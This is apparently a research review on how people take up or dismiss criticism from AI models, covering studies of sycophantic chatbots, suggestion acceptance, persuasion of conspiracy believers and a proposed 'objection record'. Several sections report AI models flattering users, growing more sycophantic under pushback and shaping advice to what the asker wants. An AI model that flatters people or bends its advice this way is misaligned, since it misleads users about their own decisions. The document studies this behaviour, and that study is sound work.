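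An agreeable assistant can also reduce the criticism people get from elsewhere. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an AI and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic AI, they were more likely than after talking to the neutral one to feel they had already discussed the situation enough, and they expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. People who feel this way might never raise the situation with a friend who would have objected to their plans.

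However, people who like an assistant may take its advice more seriously. Participants in the three-week study reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic AI's advice. People might also be more receptive to objections from an assistant that is usually supportive, provided it is willing to object, but none of these studies tested this.

### Selective adherence

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) describe a related tendency among decision-makers to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches their stereotypes or existing beliefs. They call this *selective adherence* and propose it as an alternative to automation bias.

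Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments in the Netherlands found no general automation bias, since people did not follow an algorithm more than they followed a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about someone from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern called selective adherence. But this was true whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert, so it wasn't a reaction to AI in particular. The effect did not appear when they repeated the design with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made civil servants more alert to such bias. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so the evidence for selective adherence is thin.

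Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for selective adherence in hiring. They asked 260 people to pick candidates for two jobs using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm, which participants could edit. Some participants got fair scores and others got ethnically biased ones. When asked directly, about 60% of those who got biased scores said they hadn't noticed any bias. Participants with a more negative attitude towards the people being scored were more likely to miss it, which fits selective adherence. But the researchers measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about these participants could explain the difference.

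As a group, participants relied less on the biased scores and changed more of them. Some may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without noticing the pattern. Someone who left a biased score alone may have agreed with it or never examined it. The same ambiguity arises when the café owner doesn't respond to an objection.

Selective adherence is also closer to confirmation bias than to motivated reasoning. The participants had stereotypes about the people they were judging, but they didn't stand to gain if the algorithm was right. The café owner, by contrast, is getting advice about their own work and wants the plan to succeed.

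### One verdict or several objections

Like the older advice studies, most of these experiments gave people a single verdict, for or against, so they can't show how people choose among several objections. Suppose two café owners each accept two of the five objections. One renegotiates the rent and changes the hours, while the other changes the hours and the name. Both accepted 40% of the objections, but only the second ignored every serious one. If the assistant had only said "don't open the branch", both owners might have rejected the advice, and an experiment would have recorded the same result for each.

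A single verdict also makes it hard to tell whether people are responding to how welcome the feedback is or to the information it contains. As the example with three diagnoses shows, agreement and disagreement can affect even an unbiased person differently. A list of objections could include a welcome one and an unwelcome one of equal strength, which is the comparison needed to detect selective uptake.

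People may also respond to a list of verdicts differently than they would to each verdict alone. If the effects in the self-diagnosis experiment simply added up, someone whose AI agreed on one point and disagreed on another could dismiss the disagreement and still end up 0.6 points more confident (0.96 − 0.36). But the disagreement might make the agreement more believable, because it shows that the AI doesn't approve of everything, or it might make the whole reply seem unreliable.

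Naveed and Fain's second study comes closest in this research to giving people a list of suggestions. The 198 participants wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised each after at least two rounds of AI feedback. They expanded their emails more with the objective version of the AI than with the mildly sycophantic one, but an AI grader's scores for the final emails did not differ significantly. The study compared whole drafts, which doesn't show which suggestions people took. Someone who added a polite closing line but ignored a request for the order number could have lengthened their email as much as someone who did the opposite.

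## Studies of which AI suggestions people take

Selective uptake is a pattern across several objections, so the most direct way to look for it is to record what a person does with each one. A few recent studies do this, though mostly with suggestions for improving or continuing a text rather than objections to a plan. They give better evidence that people accept too much than that they dismiss too much, partly because accepting too much is easier to study. Researchers can plant a mistake in a suggestion and count who accepts it, but to show that someone was wrong to dismiss an objection, they must first show that the objection was right. None of these studies measured people's confidence before and after, so they can't show whether picking among suggestions makes anyone overconfident.

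### Eight suggestions, four of them flawed

*Think Before You Accept*, by Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, reports the most informative experiment, which took place during a data science class at a US university. Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then gave each student eight suggestions tailored to their draft. By design, four were sound and four were flawed, with one of each for every part of the proposal.

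| Part of the proposal | Sound suggestion | Flawed suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | Add a relevant theory that supports the hypothesis | Add a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references |
| Data | Say more about how to collect the data | Add an irrelevant data source |
| Analysis | Improve the method for testing the hypothesis | Interpret the results in a way that doesn't follow |
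| Writing | Fix a real problem with clarity, organisation or grammar | Put the hypothesis after a long background section |

The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and 64 also had to write a short reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
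| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination (sound minus flawed) | 16 points | 45 points |
| Accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Having to give reasons made students much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, almost entirely because they accepted fewer bad ones. The differences in how often they accepted good suggestions, and in how many students accepted all eight, could be chance. If the requirement had only made students more suspicious, they should have accepted fewer good suggestions too. But among students who didn't accept everything, those who wrote reasons took a median of about five minutes to decide, compared with two minutes for the others. The extra time might have helped even without the writing.

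Students who gave no reasons made far more mistakes by accepting suggestions than by rejecting them. On average, each accepted 2.6 of the four flawed suggestions and rejected fewer than one of the four sound ones. However, which mistake is more common depends on how many suggestions are flawed, and Tao and colleagues point out that the study's rate of half is well above the rate for current models. If only one suggestion in ten were flawed and students accepted each kind at the same rates, they would wrongly accept 0.65 and wrongly reject 1.7 of every ten suggestions. Wrongly rejecting suggestions could therefore be the more common mistake in everyday use, even among people who accept most of what they read.

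A third group of students could accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some, much as they could with a commercial assistant. A configuration error prevented students who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so the researchers used only the initial choice between all, none and some. Of the 62 students in this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each of the eight suggestions separately. Requiring separate decisions apparently didn't make students more selective.

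The experiment varied the suggestions' quality but not how welcome they were. None of the eight was meant as an argument that the whole proposal was a bad idea, like the rent objection to the café owner's plan. The activity was also anonymous and ungraded, so students had little to lose by accepting a bad suggestion and little reason to resist a good one.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

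The written reasons show that some students gave their decisions little thought. Besides giving vague endorsements, students who accepted flawed suggestions often relied on a general rule ("extra evidence always nice") without checking whether the evidence was real, or repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Some students rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". That may have been their considered view, but they didn't identify a fault in any of the suggestions.

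Most students who rejected the illogical interpretation had spotted its error. Students were worse at recognizing that the made-up theory was false. Of the 24 who rejected it because it didn't fit their argument, 18 gave no other reason and showed no sign of noticing this. One asked why they would include evidence against their own side.

This case is the closest the experiment comes to selective uptake. The student was right to reject the theory, but the same reasoning would also rule out a real theory backed by good evidence. The rejection still counts as a success in the acceptance rates, so a person can score well on discrimination while rejecting suggestions because they are unwelcome. The student may not have been motivated by a wish to be right, though, since Tao and colleagues suggest that some students mistakenly believed academic writing should avoid counterarguments.

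Students who caught the fabrication had often tried to look up the theory or already knew something about how people learn. Written reasons may therefore help knowledgeable people most. The researchers couldn't test this because the anonymous design gave them no measure of students' prior knowledge.

Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 156 Pakistani students in which 35% said they accepted AI suggestions for their academic writing without evaluating them critically.

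### Choosing by agreement

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. An AI autocomplete had offered to continue their text whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had randomly set it to either praise or criticise social media. Each writer then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking when each suggestion appeared.

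Most writers accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, and some accepted anything that didn't contradict what they planned to say. They also liked the polished prose and found it easier to judge a sentence than to write one. They rejected suggestions that they disagreed with, that didn't match their experience or that didn't sound like them. Two writers trusted the autocomplete so much that they began accepting sentences before they finished reading them.

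This is good evidence that people choose suggestions they agree with, but it isn't evidence of motivated reasoning. An opinion piece is supposed to contain the writer's opinions, so it is honest to leave out a sentence you believe is false. The writers also had little to gain from social media being good or bad.

A motive would be visible when a person believes a suggestion but doesn't want it to be true. One writer was in roughly this position. The writer had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but the autocomplete brought up fake news and harassment. The writer accepted these suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A café owner who treated objections the same way would accept the one about the rent.

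Another writer said the AI had not influenced them because they had chosen not to use some of its suggestions. The café owner reasons the opposite way, taking the objections they accepted as a sign that they had listened. Neither inference is sound, because influence and listening both depend on which suggestions a person accepted and why.

Suggestions can also influence people who reject them. Two writers disliked suggestions so much that they wrote rebuttals, so the AI still determined their topic. Bhat and colleagues looked for the same effect in logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, enough to raise a 10% chance to 31%. Counting only the words people typed themselves, the odds were 65% higher, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 15%. Some of this association may exist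 because the autocomplete was continuing text that was already heading towards the topic. But people were randomly assigned a favourable or critical autocomplete, and the essays of the two groups also differed in the expected direction.

### Most dismissals leave no trace

In everyday use, nobody asks people to mark each AI suggestion as accepted or rejected, so researchers have to work from chat logs. Users rarely comment on what an AI has told them. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained user feedback.

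Other counts are higher, because the share depends on which conversations and comments researchers include. The 3.89% comes from work on a dataset called WildFeedback. In the paper describing the dataset, *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) report feedback in 12.8% of conversations, but they count only those with more than one turn. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found feedback in 77 of 223 conversations, about a third. They counted rephrasing a request or asking for clarification as feedback, and these made up 61 of the 101 cases.

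All three figures concern users' reactions to the quality of the AI's answers, and in most of these conversations the AI probably hadn't criticised anything, so the figures don't estimate how often people dismiss objections. They do suggest that most dismissals wouldn't show up in a log, since most users don't comment even when they are free to. Acceptance may show up even less often. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 times as many negative comments as positive ones, which makes sense because users can get a better answer by correcting a model but not by thanking it. If a café owner followed the AI's advice about opening hours and ignored its advice about rent, without commenting on either, the log would look the same as if they had done the reverse.

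Silence is also hard to interpret without knowing what the user was silent about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out a category called "Ignore and Continue", in which a user passes over an error, because it is meaningful only if someone has already marked the error. Researchers had marked errors in 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, and found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. If each piece of feedback concerned a single error, users let at least 37 errors pass without comment. To study silent dismissal, someone would similarly have to identify every objection the AI had raised.

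Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about why they give so little feedback. Many found it quicker to fix a poor answer themselves or start a new conversation. Others struggled to explain what was wrong, and some less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback at all. So a café owner who says nothing about the rent may be avoiding the subject, or may have a good answer that they see no point in typing. If they start a new conversation, though, an assistant with no memory of the old one will have no record that the objection was raised.

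### When users push back

AI companies can study many more conversations than outside researchers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. According to ThePrint's *Asking Claude for health or legal tips?* (2026), the figure for parenting was 7.9%.

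Conversation length alone could explain why people pushed back more when discussing relationships than when discussing parenting, even if they were no more defensive about relationships. Conversations about relationships averaged 22 turns, while those about parenting averaged fewer than seven. If the chance of pushback were the same at every turn, a rate of 7.9% over seven turns would become about 23% over 22 turns. However, pushing back also makes a conversation longer.

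Users who push back are also not necessarily dismissing Claude's points. ThePrint reports that 38% of users redirected Claude by adding details partway through a conversation. Some of those details may have answered Claude's points, while others may only have pressured it into giving way. The percentages don't separate the two.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. The pushback may have caused some of the sycophancy, but both could also be more common when a conversation is emotional or one-sided. Another version of Claude classified the conversations, and Anthropic accepts that it may have misclassified some. The company also acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or how people acted afterwards.

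Anthropic has also studied people who accept too much of what AI suggests. Its *AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude produced something finished, such as a document or code, with conversations in which it didn't. Users gave more detailed instructions when Claude produced something finished, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. These gaps are small, and some users may have checked the work elsewhere, for instance by running the code. Still, a business owner might look less critically at a neatly formatted business plan than at rough notes with the same content.

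Extreme deference seems to be rare. Anthropic searched 1.5 million conversations for cases where Claude's influence might have fundamentally compromised a person's judgment. The rate ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations, depending on the subject. Users tended to view these exchanges favourably, so their ratings would be a poor way to detect the problem.

### Users who distrust praise

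Some people try to make their assistants more critical. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. One user who relied on ChatGPT for a startup tested it with weak business ideas, found that it supported them all, and later instructed it to challenge faulty reasoning. Others compared answers from several models or worded their questions to hide which answer they wanted. One had learned to skip the compliments and read only what followed.

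People who skip the compliments are also being selective, but unlike the café owner, they discard the welcome part of the reply. This shouldn't be taken as typical, because the researchers searched for words related to sycophancy and so mostly found people who had already noticed it. The posts also contain more about how people ask for criticism than about what they do with it.

One user did say that ChatGPT's flattery had convinced them their project would succeed. When they learned that the praise was unreliable, they lost all motivation and quit. This is a single anonymous account, and the confidence came from praise rather than from surviving criticism. It also suggests that people can overcorrect, since discovering that praise was worthless is a reason to return to one's earlier estimate, not to fall below it. If praise alone had raised the café owner's confidence from 70% to 87%, learning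 that it was empty should bring it back to 70%, which might still be a good enough chance to go ahead.

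## Experiments in which AI arguments change minds

Several experiments have found that, on average, people who read AI arguments against their views moved towards the AI's position, in some cases even when they held those views firmly or the AI was also flattering them. If people simply dismissed unwelcome points from an AI, their views should have stayed the same or grown stronger, so this is good evidence that criticism from an AI can persuade people. But the experiments mostly measured people's final views, not which arguments they accepted.

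### A flattering chatbot that narrowed disagreements

Most surprisingly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Each participant faced 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Whether they decided at once or first talked to the chatbot for about three minutes was random.

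Among people who decided immediately, the choices of those who leaned opposite ways were about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot narrowed that gap by about a fifth, with both sides moving by similar amounts. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. For example, one participant was leaning towards signing up for many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would mean more money but kept warning that the work could become tedious, and the participant settled on 10 of a possible 20 jobs.

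When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. The survey had just asked about sycophancy, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic. The chatbot was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of 102 other models that received the same opening messages.

In the transcripts, each extra supporting argument went with a gap that was 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each extra opposing argument with a gap that was 0.24 standard deviations narrower. Supporting arguments may therefore have had slightly more influence, as selective uptake predicts, but the difference could be chance. These results don't support the idea that opposing arguments had more effect because participants had already thought of the arguments on their own side. Opposing arguments also showed no sign of working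 better when the chatbot included more supporting ones. These are only correlations, since nobody randomly assigned the arguments.

People don't move further apart, though we might expect them to if the chatbot gives more supporting arguments than opposing ones and the supporting ones count at least as much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this is because people expect flattery and allow for it.

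Suppose two people are considering opening the same café branch. The optimist expects it to make $400 a week, and the pessimist expects it to lose $400. An AI assistant's unbiased estimate would be a profit of $100, but it shifts its answer by $200 in the direction the user leans, so it gives the optimist an estimate of $300 and the pessimist −$100. If both users know about the shift, they can remove it and recover the $100 estimate. If they then average that with their own estimates, the optimist ends up at $250 and the pessimist at −$150, which halves the gap between them.

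| Assistant's slant | Slant the users expect | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | $400 | −$400 | $800 |
| $200 | $200 | $250 | −$150 | $400 |
| $200 | $0 | $350 | −$250 | $600 |
| $600 | $200 | $450 | −$350 | $800 |

In general, if *w* is the weight that users give the advice,

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − original gap]

Sycophancy that users expect therefore does no harm in this model, while sycophancy that takes them by surprise does.

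Two other results fit the model. In a third condition, the chatbot was instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning. It was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning, compared with 29 for the ordinary version. People who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who hadn't chatted at all, as in the last row of the table. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did (0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10), perhaps because they had learned to expect flattery. But the frequent users also found the conversations more useful, which could explain the difference instead.

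Correcting for flattery is probably harder than the model suggests. Users can adjust a forecast for a known slant, but an owner whose assistant never mentions the rent can't learn of that objection by discounting the praise.

### Surer of the choice, but not of the first instinct

Conlon and Schwardmann asked about confidence in two ways. On tasks with no right answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more certain that their final choice was the best one for them (by 0.13 standard deviations). But it did not make them more confident in their initial leaning, and may have made them slightly less so. An owner could similarly leave a conversation less sure about opening a large branch but quite sure about opening a small one.

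The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty about the final choice by a further 0.20 standard deviations. It also made people more confident in the direction they had first leaned, although their choices were no more extreme than those of people who hadn't chatted. They were much like the café owner, who keeps the same plan but feels surer of it. We can't say whether the extra confidence was justified on tasks without a right answer. On tasks with a right answer, the more sycophantic chatbot made people about as certain as the ordinary one did, and there is no evidence that it made them more accurate.

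The tasks were also unlike the café owner's decision. Participants had formed their leanings moments earlier rather than over a year of planning, and in most tasks they could win at most a few dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices when those choices involve their identity. The estimated convergence was less than half as large in moral tasks as in the others, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

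### Conspiracy beliefs and the role of facts

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because people have often believed them for years. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they found convincing, gave their reasons, and rated their confidence in an AI-written summary of the theory from 0 to 100. In the standard version, an AI then argued against the theory over several turns, responding to the participant's reasons.

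In the second experiment, average confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9. Most people still believed the theory, but less confidently, and 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side. Among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, average confidence fell by only 1.4 points.

The first experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

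| Version of the conversation | Average fall in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so the other features may have small effects.

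Someone could also give up one piece of evidence and keep the theory. To check for this, Costello and colleagues had some participants rate a version of their belief that left out the specific evidence they had cited. Confidence in this version fell by 13.3 points, so people had come to doubt the theory itself.

These results suggest that an assistant should support the rent objection with figures, since "Rents there can be high" is closer to the version without evidence than to the standard one. But the AI could draw on a great deal of public evidence about whether the moon landing was faked, while most of the evidence about what the café's second branch could earn is in the owner's accounts.

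### What unpersuaded people said

In the first experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to explain why they had or hadn't found the AI persuasive. Apart from those in the version without evidence, 1,058 people gave usable explanations, and about 45% of them had not lowered their confidence. Some of these people complained that the AI's comments lacked depth or evidence, while others thought it was untrustworthy or biased. Only 11% mentioned anything good about what it had said.

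It is hard to know how much of this to believe. People may say "not enough evidence" because an argument is weak or because they don't want to accept it. The question also invited criticism by asking these participants why the comments were unpersuasive. People changed their views less if they thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak, but this result is similarly ambiguous. They may have been dismissing good arguments for years or have heard only bad ones.

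Distrust of AI made some difference to the effect but didn't eliminate it. Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment with two earlier ones and found that AI arguments still lowered confidence by about 11 points among people with fairly low trust in AI. So the café owner could doubt the assistant in general and still be persuaded by a specific, well-supported point about the rent.

### Warning people that the AI is against them

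Distrust matters more when people have a reason to think the AI favors the other political side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had three turns to change their minds and was told to be as persuasive as possible without making up evidence.

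Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning added facts about the political ties of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Others read a general warning that AI systems can be biased, or read nothing.

| Warning | Fall in agreement (0–4 scale) |
| --- | --- |
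| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| Same, plus Altman's political ties | 0.86 |

Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely reversed their view. With the strongest warning, 22.1% did. The general warning made no detectable difference, so a standard notice that AI can make mistakes may do little to change how people treat its arguments. (Every participant had at least moderately agreed with the mistaken belief, and everyone had the conversation, so some of the 1.20-point fall might have happened without it. That doesn't affect the comparison between people who read different warnings.)

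People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and the transcripts showed little sign that they had become dismissive or lost interest. They seem to have answered objections instead of dismissing them, unlike the café owner, who used the assistant's ignorance as a reason not to discuss the rent at all.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think the extra arguing fits motivated reasoning, in which people defend their party against a hostile source. But it is also sensible to question a source more closely after learning that it may be biased, because it may leave out evidence for the other side. The experiment didn't tell anyone that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party, which could have helped distinguish the two explanations. Someone who was just being careful should have become more sceptical after such a warning too, while a loyal partisan might have relaxed. The warnings that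 were given worked about equally well on strong and weak partisans, which is a little surprising if party loyalty was the cause.

Arguing back doesn't necessarily protect a view, either. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had some of their 527 American participants defend their own position on a political issue, such as voting by mail, against a chatbot that took the other side. Others defended theirs alone in an essay. Those who argued with the chatbot moved further towards the opposing position than those who wrote essays, by a little under half a standard deviation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tormala and Petty's work, which might lead us to expect that successfully fending off objections would make people surer of their views. The participants may not have felt successful, and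 the researchers measured their position on the issue, not their certainty. Only 58 people wrote essays, and some of them had to argue against their own side, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Less confident people change more easily

People change their answers more readily when they weren't sure to begin with. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan about two moral dilemmas. In one, a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. ChatGPT then argued against whatever answer each participant had given.

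About 32% reversed their answer to the first dilemma and 37% to the second. People who had been less confident or had found the decision harder were more likely to reverse, but neither trust in AI nor experience with it predicted who would. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on a test of cognitive ability were more likely to go along with ChatGPT.

As this last result shows, changing one's mind isn't always good. ChatGPT argued against whichever answer the participant gave, so people who changed their answers may have been deferring to it rather than weighing its reasons. The study also had no group that answered twice without reading a counterargument. Some people might have changed their answers anyway, particularly those who were unsure.

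An experiment whose questions have correct answers can show whether people change their minds for the better. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In one condition, each participant read a debate between two copies of the same AI model, one arguing for the right answer and the other for the wrong one. In another, a single AI argued for one answer and the participant could question it.

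| | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

People in the second row may have followed the single AI and still ended up no more accurate overall, because it argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others. A debate at least lets people compare the arguments for both answers. The gain from debate was larger for people who started out less confident, in line with the results for the moral dilemmas. But when Carro and colleagues tested people on a related question that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance. The project had 507 human participants across five experiments, so each comparison is fairly small.

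An owner who asks only for objections is in a situation closer to the single AI than to the debate. They know the assistant would have produced objections to any plan, and they have to supply the other side themselves. Asking for the best case on each side might make it easier to see that the objection about rent is strong and the one about the name is not. But it would also give an owner who wants to open the branch more supporting arguments to choose from.

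### Advice that changed nothing

AI advice doesn't always affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants in a £97 lottery decided how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. These groups pledged an average of £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40 respectively, and the differences could be due to chance. The ChatGPT group nevertheless rated the advice they received as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the group with human advisers rated theirs.

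Participants may have admired the AI's advice, but it gave them little to ignore. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. When the researchers put the decision directly to the model, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as human advisers' suggestions.

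The study is therefore a poor test of how people respond to disagreement, though it shows how much an assistant's advice can depend on who is asking. Flattery could also have affected donations without changing the average, for example if ChatGPT had encouraged generous people to give £10 more and less generous people £10 less. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem by comparing people who leaned in opposite directions.

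### Why disagreement works in some experiments and not in others

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. Atamer and colleagues found that people's confidence did not drop significantly when an AI disagreed with them about personal dilemmas, and Velez and Liu found that civil arguments against people's most deeply held political positions barely affected their certainty.

Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. Average confidence may barely change even when many people switch sides, as in the self-diagnosis experiment. Costello and colleagues asked about the same statement before and after the conversation, so people who lost confidence in their original belief gave a lower rating the second time.

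People in the self-diagnosis experiment heard only two or three sentences from the AI, but length alone probably doesn't explain why those sentences failed. In the second experiment on conspiracy theories, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who chatted for longer did not converge more. A few sentences probably fail when they have no room for evidence.

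It also doesn't seem to matter much whether the AI is instructed to persuade. The AI instructed to inform people about conspiracy theories worked about as well as the one instructed to persuade them, and Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot had no instructions to change anyone's mind. It matters more whether the AI presents the opposing case at all, and the donation study shows that it may not do so without instructions.

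The role of personal stakes is less clear, because none of these experiments gave the same argument to people with more and less to lose. In the closest evidence, confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. This difference could be due to chance, and even the smaller drop is substantial.

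People who defended their political views in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues still shifted somewhat, so identity doesn't make people immovable. Starting confidence doesn't seem to explain the remaining differences between the studies. Velez and Liu's participants were almost certain of their views at the start, while the conspiracy believers averaged about 80 out of 100, but the most confident conspiracy believers moved about as much as the others. The type of belief may matter more. Whether the moon landing was faked is a question of fact, while a position on abortion also depends on values, which evidence can't settle. The café owner's belief that the branch will succeed is closer to a factual belief, although the wish to own two cafés is a preference.

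The most important difference for selective uptake is that the AI's arguments in the experiments on conspiracy theories and economic beliefs all counted against the same belief, so a person could not accept a harmless one and feel that the belief had improved. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked and accepts even the weakest objection is left with a slightly weaker theory, whereas the café owner who accepts the weakest objection gets a better name for the café and can feel that the plan has improved. In most of the conversations, people could choose which of the AI's points to answer, but the researchers didn't report which points each person accepted or passed over.

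## Whether assistants should record dismissed criticisms and raise them again

An *objection record* is an AI assistant's list of the objections it raised and what the user did with each one. Zimmermann found that people tend to forget unwelcome feedback, so the record could remind the café owner about the rent before they sign the lease. It could also show the owner that three of the five objections never got an answer, which is easy to overlook because most dismissals leave no trace in a chat log. Researchers have proposed several similar systems but haven't tested whether any of them improves people's decisions.

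### How a record would work

The assistant first splits its criticism into separate items. "Rents there are high and you'd need two more baristas" contains two objections, and a café owner who answers one can seem to have answered both. Splitting too finely can list one worry several times, which makes the case against the branch look stronger than it is.

Next, the assistant rates how much each objection would matter if it were true, regardless of how likely that is. An owner who thinks the assistant is wrong about the rent can still agree that an unaffordable rent would close the branch. The assistant should rate the objections before the owner responds, because a sycophantic assistant might otherwise downgrade whatever the owner disliked.

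The assistant then logs the owner's response to each item as accepted, answered with a reason, dismissed without one, or never mentioned. Software can already do part of this. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a debate system in which a language model keeps a list of each speaker's commitments. Separate prompts check whether a message adds, concedes or withdraws a claim, and they compare meanings so that a reworded claim doesn't become a second entry. Silence is harder to log because there is no message to check, so the assistant has to search its list for objections the owner never mentioned.

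An objection should count as "answered" once the owner has given a relevant reason, whether or not the assistant finds it convincing. Otherwise the assistant would be judging its own objections. The owner should also be able to close an objection by accepting the risk, for example by saying they can afford to lose the money.

After these steps, the café owner's record might look like this:

| Objection | If true | What the owner did | Still open? | What would help settle it |
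| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | Could close the branch | Dismissed: "doesn't know my customers" | Yes | An estimate of weekly takings, based on the first café's accounts |
| Staffing | Could close the branch | Dismissed with the same remark | Yes | Asking whether current staff would move |
| Rival café | Could close the branch | Dismissed with the same remark | Yes | Counting the rival's customers on a weekday |
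| Name | Minor | Accepted | No | – |
| Opening hours | Minor | Accepted | No | – |

An owner who remembers accepting two of five objections may feel that they listened. The table shows that they accepted none of the three about problems that could close the branch. Seeing the same remark beside three different problems might also help them notice that it doesn't answer any of them.

### Choosing the moment and the words

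The last step is deciding when to raise an open objection again. A good time is when the owner announces a decision or is about to do something hard to reverse, such as signing the lease. A reminder the day after signing can do little except cause regret. It also makes sense to raise the objection again when there is new information, such as the landlord raising the rent.

In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026) suggest how to decide whether a challenge is worth the interruption. The assistant should give priority to a doubt if the decision depends on it and resolving it could change what the person does.

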